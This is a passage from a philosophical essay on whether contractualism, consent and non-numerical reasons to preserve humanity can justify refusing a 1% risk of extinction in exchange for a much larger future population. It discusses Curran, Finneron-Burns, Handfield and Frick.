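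In the opening case, each of about eight billion people can complain that the gamble gives them a 1% chance of dying. Nobody can complain about refusing it, because people now alive would lose nothing and the extra people would never exist to be made worse off. Since only the gamble gives anyone a complaint, contractualism rules it out, however many people it might create.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. It seems to follow that if everyone freely and happily decided not to have children, humanity could die out without wronging anyone. Risking extinction to create vast numbers of happy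 people is different because it threatens existing people with death.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) object to the assumption that merely possible people can't be harmed by never existing. If these people did have complaints, contractualism might support the trade even without adding them together. Someone who would otherwise never live has a whole life at stake, while each person now alive faces only a 1% chance of losing the rest of theirs.

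But it is hard to say who would have such a complaint. Countless accidents determine who is born, so any particular possible person has almost no chance of existing even if the gamble succeeds. Only a description such as "the first person born in the larger settlement" picks out someone with a good chance of living. A couple who decided not to have a child would also face complaints from all the children they might have had. Most people attracted to contractualism would find that hard to accept.

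### How much a 1% risk counts

The opening case is easy for a contractualist because the gamble benefits no one now alive. If it also benefited some living people, people on both sides would have complaints, and the strength of those complaints would matter.

Curran uses an example about a pill to explain the two usual ways of measuring complaints under risk. One person in a group of a million will die of a disease, but nobody knows who. The pill prevents the death but causes nausea in everyone who takes it, and for each person the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death. On the *ex ante* view, which considers each person's prospects in advance, the pill is in nobody's interest. On the *ex post* view, which considers what will happen to people, one person has a complaint of certain death against withholding the pill, and this outweighs anyone's complaint of nausea.

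A 1% risk of immediate death reduces the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left by 0.4 years, or about five months. On the *ex ante* view, if success would add more than five months to her life, the gamble is in her interest and she has no complaint. So a fairly small benefit could remove the objection for most people.

Curran argues that the *ex post* view doesn't take extinction more seriously when everyone shares the same risk, although it seems likely to. In her main example, a philanthropist can either save ten dying patients or fund research that halves a country's one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation. If each person's risk were independent, the philanthropist could expect about 50 people to survive because of the research. But the catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, so each person's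 complaint about dying is discounted to one in two million, the amount by which the research reduces the risk. Curran concludes that contractualists should save the ten patients.

She is discussing whom to help rather than whom we may endanger, but discounting also has a strange result for the gamble with extinction. If eight billion people each faced an independent 1% risk of death, about 80 million would almost certainly die, and there would be 80 million complaints of nearly certain death. With a 1% risk of extinction, there are eight billion complaints, each discounted by 99%. Imposing the independent risks is therefore much harder to justify, although the expected number of deaths is the same and only the risk of extinction could end humanity. Curran thinks it is reasonable to treat such cases differently, because how we can justify an act depends on what we expect to happen. But this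 makes contractualism a poor explanation of why risking extinction would be especially bad.

### One patient against everyone

Suppose the gamble would also cure a dying patient, who would then live another 40 years. She gains a 99% chance of those years, or 39.6 expected years, while everyone else with 40 years left loses 0.4 expected years. Her complaint against refusing is 99 times as strong as any of theirs against accepting. If contractualists compare complaints one at a time and measure them only by welfare, they have to risk everyone's life to save hers.

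Curran discusses a similar problem in which a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city, and the money that would protect them could instead cure one man, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but contractualism seems to require curing Donald. Curran admits that this is hard to accept. One of her replies is that we should judge whole programmes of disaster prevention rather than single projects, because a whole programme will almost certainly save lives at some point.

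The same reply strengthens the case against the gamble. If humanity accepted a 1% risk of extinction every time this would save one patient, it would have a 63% chance of being extinct after 100 decisions. Everyone would have a strong complaint against that policy. But it is hard to decide which programme an act belongs to. Curran points out that a useless project could be justified by attaching it to a successful programme, and a defender of the gamble could say that humanity will take it only once.

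Another solution is to let complaints add up when they are serious enough compared with the strongest complaint on the other side. Curran describes a test based on Alex Voorhoeve's work. A risk is serious enough if someone could permissibly refuse to take it even when taking it would save another person from the greater harm. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. He ought to cross, so his tiny risk of death doesn't count against the child's likely death.

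A 1% chance of death is a much greater risk than crossing a road, and many people would think nobody has to accept it to save a stranger. If so, the eight billion complaints can be added together and easily outweigh the patient's. But a one-in-a-million risk is more like Harry's, so the complaints would not count, even though the gamble would still cause 8,000 deaths in expectation.

### Why we can't forbid every risk

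Contractualists could avoid these results by not discounting complaints. Anyone who might die would then have as strong a complaint as someone certain to die, and a 1% risk of extinction would be as objectionable as certain extinction. But a one-in-a-trillion risk would be equally objectionable.

Curran gives the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers a great deal of time but create a tiny risk that a plane falls on the only inhabitant of a remote island. Almost everyone would allow the flights. But if the islander's complaint counted as a full complaint of death, however unlikely his death was, no amount of convenience could justify them. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents a dilemma in which basing objections on actual outcomes makes most public policy difficult to justify, while basing them only on expected outcomes may leave contractualism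 with little to add to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that considers both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

A right against being put in danger needs similar limits. If it covered every risk, it would forbid flying and driving. A more plausible right protects people against serious risks that they haven't accepted and that bring them no benefit. This distinguishes the gamble from most everyday risks. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone benefits from roads, and a ban on driving would leave many people worse off. In the opening case, a ban on the gamble would leave no one now alive worse off.

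Another difference is that extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often see compensation as part of what makes risky activities permissible, and argues that the *ex ante* view can't explain why victims should receive it. Any compensation for extinction would have to be paid beforehand, like extra wages for a dangerous job, and go to everyone.

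### What consent would require

People can accept risks that it would be wrong to impose on them, so the clearest way to justify the gamble would be for everyone to agree to it. But even if only one person in a million refused, that would be 8,000 people, and small children can't consent at all. Requiring unanimous consent therefore amounts to a ban. It lets any one person stop a project that everyone else wants, which seems unfair if the others would gain a great deal, but less so if the project is meant only to create additional people.

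In principle, people could decide by majority vote whether to take the gamble. Voters and their representatives already approve policies that will kill some people, including wars. But opponents of those policies can usually campaign to reverse them, and some can move away. Nobody could escape this gamble or reverse it if it failed. If 60% of people voted in favour, the other 3.2 billion would face a 1% risk of death against their will, with an expected 32 million deaths among them. A majority could also choose to endanger a minority for its own benefit, which rights are supposed to prevent.

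Hypothetical consent means that people would agree if they understood the choice. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious patient, because they can't ask. But most people now alive could say what they want. A surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking wrongs her, even if the operation is in her interest. Hypothetical consent is therefore most useful for young children, whose parents may agree to a dangerous operation if the child needs it.

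Whether people now alive may be exposed to the risk depends partly on what they would get in return. In the opening case, someone who cared only about herself would have no reason to agree. If success brought her the very long life that Bostrom's model describes, she might have a good reason, and so might most other people. That would make the gamble much easier to defend, but it wouldn't justify imposing the risk on someone who understands the offer and still refuses. People who would receive little or nothing have a stronger objection than those who would receive a longer life, and their objection stands even if people would benefit on average.

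Even unanimous consent might not justify the risk. People can accept a risk to their own lives, but it is less clear that one generation has the right to accept the end of humanity.

### Reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on numbers

Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives. The difference from extinction is that other people will live on after them. One explanation of why this matters is that it allows more happy people to exist, but there are other explanations.

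Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on there being people after us who value similar things. People work on cures, institutions and traditions that they expect others to continue, and these projects end if humanity ends with them. Handfield, in *A good exit*, considers what we would lose without successors the most powerful reason for prolonging humanity's existence. James Lenman compares this loss to learning that you can't have the children you had planned on.

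Handfield divides the well-being of a generation into two parts:

well-being = private goods + shared goods.

Private goods are those a generation produces and enjoys itself. Shared goods depend on later generations continuing its projects. He assumes that projects need to continue for a long but finite time. Suppose that shared goods are worth 3 to people now alive if humanity lasts for many more generations, and 0 if it ends with them. A future population a million times larger would leave this figure at about 3, because the smaller population could continue the same projects. For shared goods, the trade therefore carries a 1% chance of losing 3 and brings almost nothing in return.

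Sudden extinction would not necessarily weaken this reason. People suffer psychological trauma only if they know what is coming, but if what matters is actually having successors, they lose something even if they never find out. A contractualist could count this loss as part of each person's complaint, since it concerns that person's own projects.

Handfield thinks reasons of this kind are mainly partial. Some generation has to be the last, because the universe will eventually be unable to support life, but each generation has a special reason not to be the last. That reason can conflict with what is best overall. If all later generations would have wretched lives, for example, it would be better for humanity to end, but people might still want successors to continue their work. The wish to have successors is therefore not always a good enough reason to create them.

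He also doubts that a longer history is better in itself. He compares a crowded population that lasts a short time with a sparse one that lasts much longer, where each life in one is matched by an equally good life in the other. He sees no reason to prefer either. If he is right, anyone who defends the trade because it could lengthen human history has to explain what good the extra time would do.

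Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the less personal reason that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake. The right response to such a thing may be to preserve it rather than to produce as much of it as possible. Someone who loves a painting wouldn't accept a 1% chance of destroying it in return for a million equally good paintings. Likewise, someone who values humanity for its own sake can oppose the trade while seeing no value in adding happy people. This gives people who believe that extra lives are neutral a reason to condemn extinction, which is otherwise difficult on their view.

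But if final value is simply one more quantity to add up, it is unlikely to change a total utilitarian's answer. Let the smaller future be worth 1, the larger one a million, and humanity's survival an additional h in either case. Refusing is better only if

1 + h > 0.99 × (1,000,000 + h),

which requires h to be greater than about 99 million. Humanity's survival would have to be worth 99 million times as much as all the happiness in the smaller future. The argument works better for someone who rejects the total view, or who thinks that we may not gamble with some things however much we could gain.

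The desire to preserve humanity can also support taking a risk. If humanity had a 5% chance of dying out without the gamble, and the gamble would end that danger but carry a 1% risk of extinction, someone who wanted to preserve humanity should accept it.

### What refusing costs

A consequentialist can reply that these objections consider only the people the gamble might kill. If success would cure ageing and disease, refusing the gamble would leave people to die, and their deaths would be just as bad as those caused by failure. A 1% risk to eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths in expectation. Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, so ending all of these deaths 16 months sooner would save about as many lives.

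Contractualists can accept part of this reply, because people who would die without the cure have complaints too. Future people's complaints about delay would be weaker. Curran considers bringing progress forward by five years, and thinks each future person would probably gain only a little, even if the total benefit were very large. The reply is therefore strongest for a gamble that saves people now alive. It gives no reason to gamble in the opening case, where they would lose nothing if the gamble were refused.

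Many people would also deny that refusing to gamble is as bad as killing. If the two were equivalent, it would be no worse to kill 80 million people for certain to get the cure 16 months sooner than to wait. A consequentialist can say that mass killing would have terrible further effects, such as fear and war, but most people think it would be wrong even without them.

The strength of a patient's complaint also depends on her chance of being cured without the gamble. If the gamble gives her a 99% chance of a cure and she has no other hope, refusing it takes away her only chance. If ordinary medical research gives her a 50% chance of the same cure in time, the gamble adds only 49 percentage points. She could have no complaint at all if a safer version of the technology would arrive before she died.
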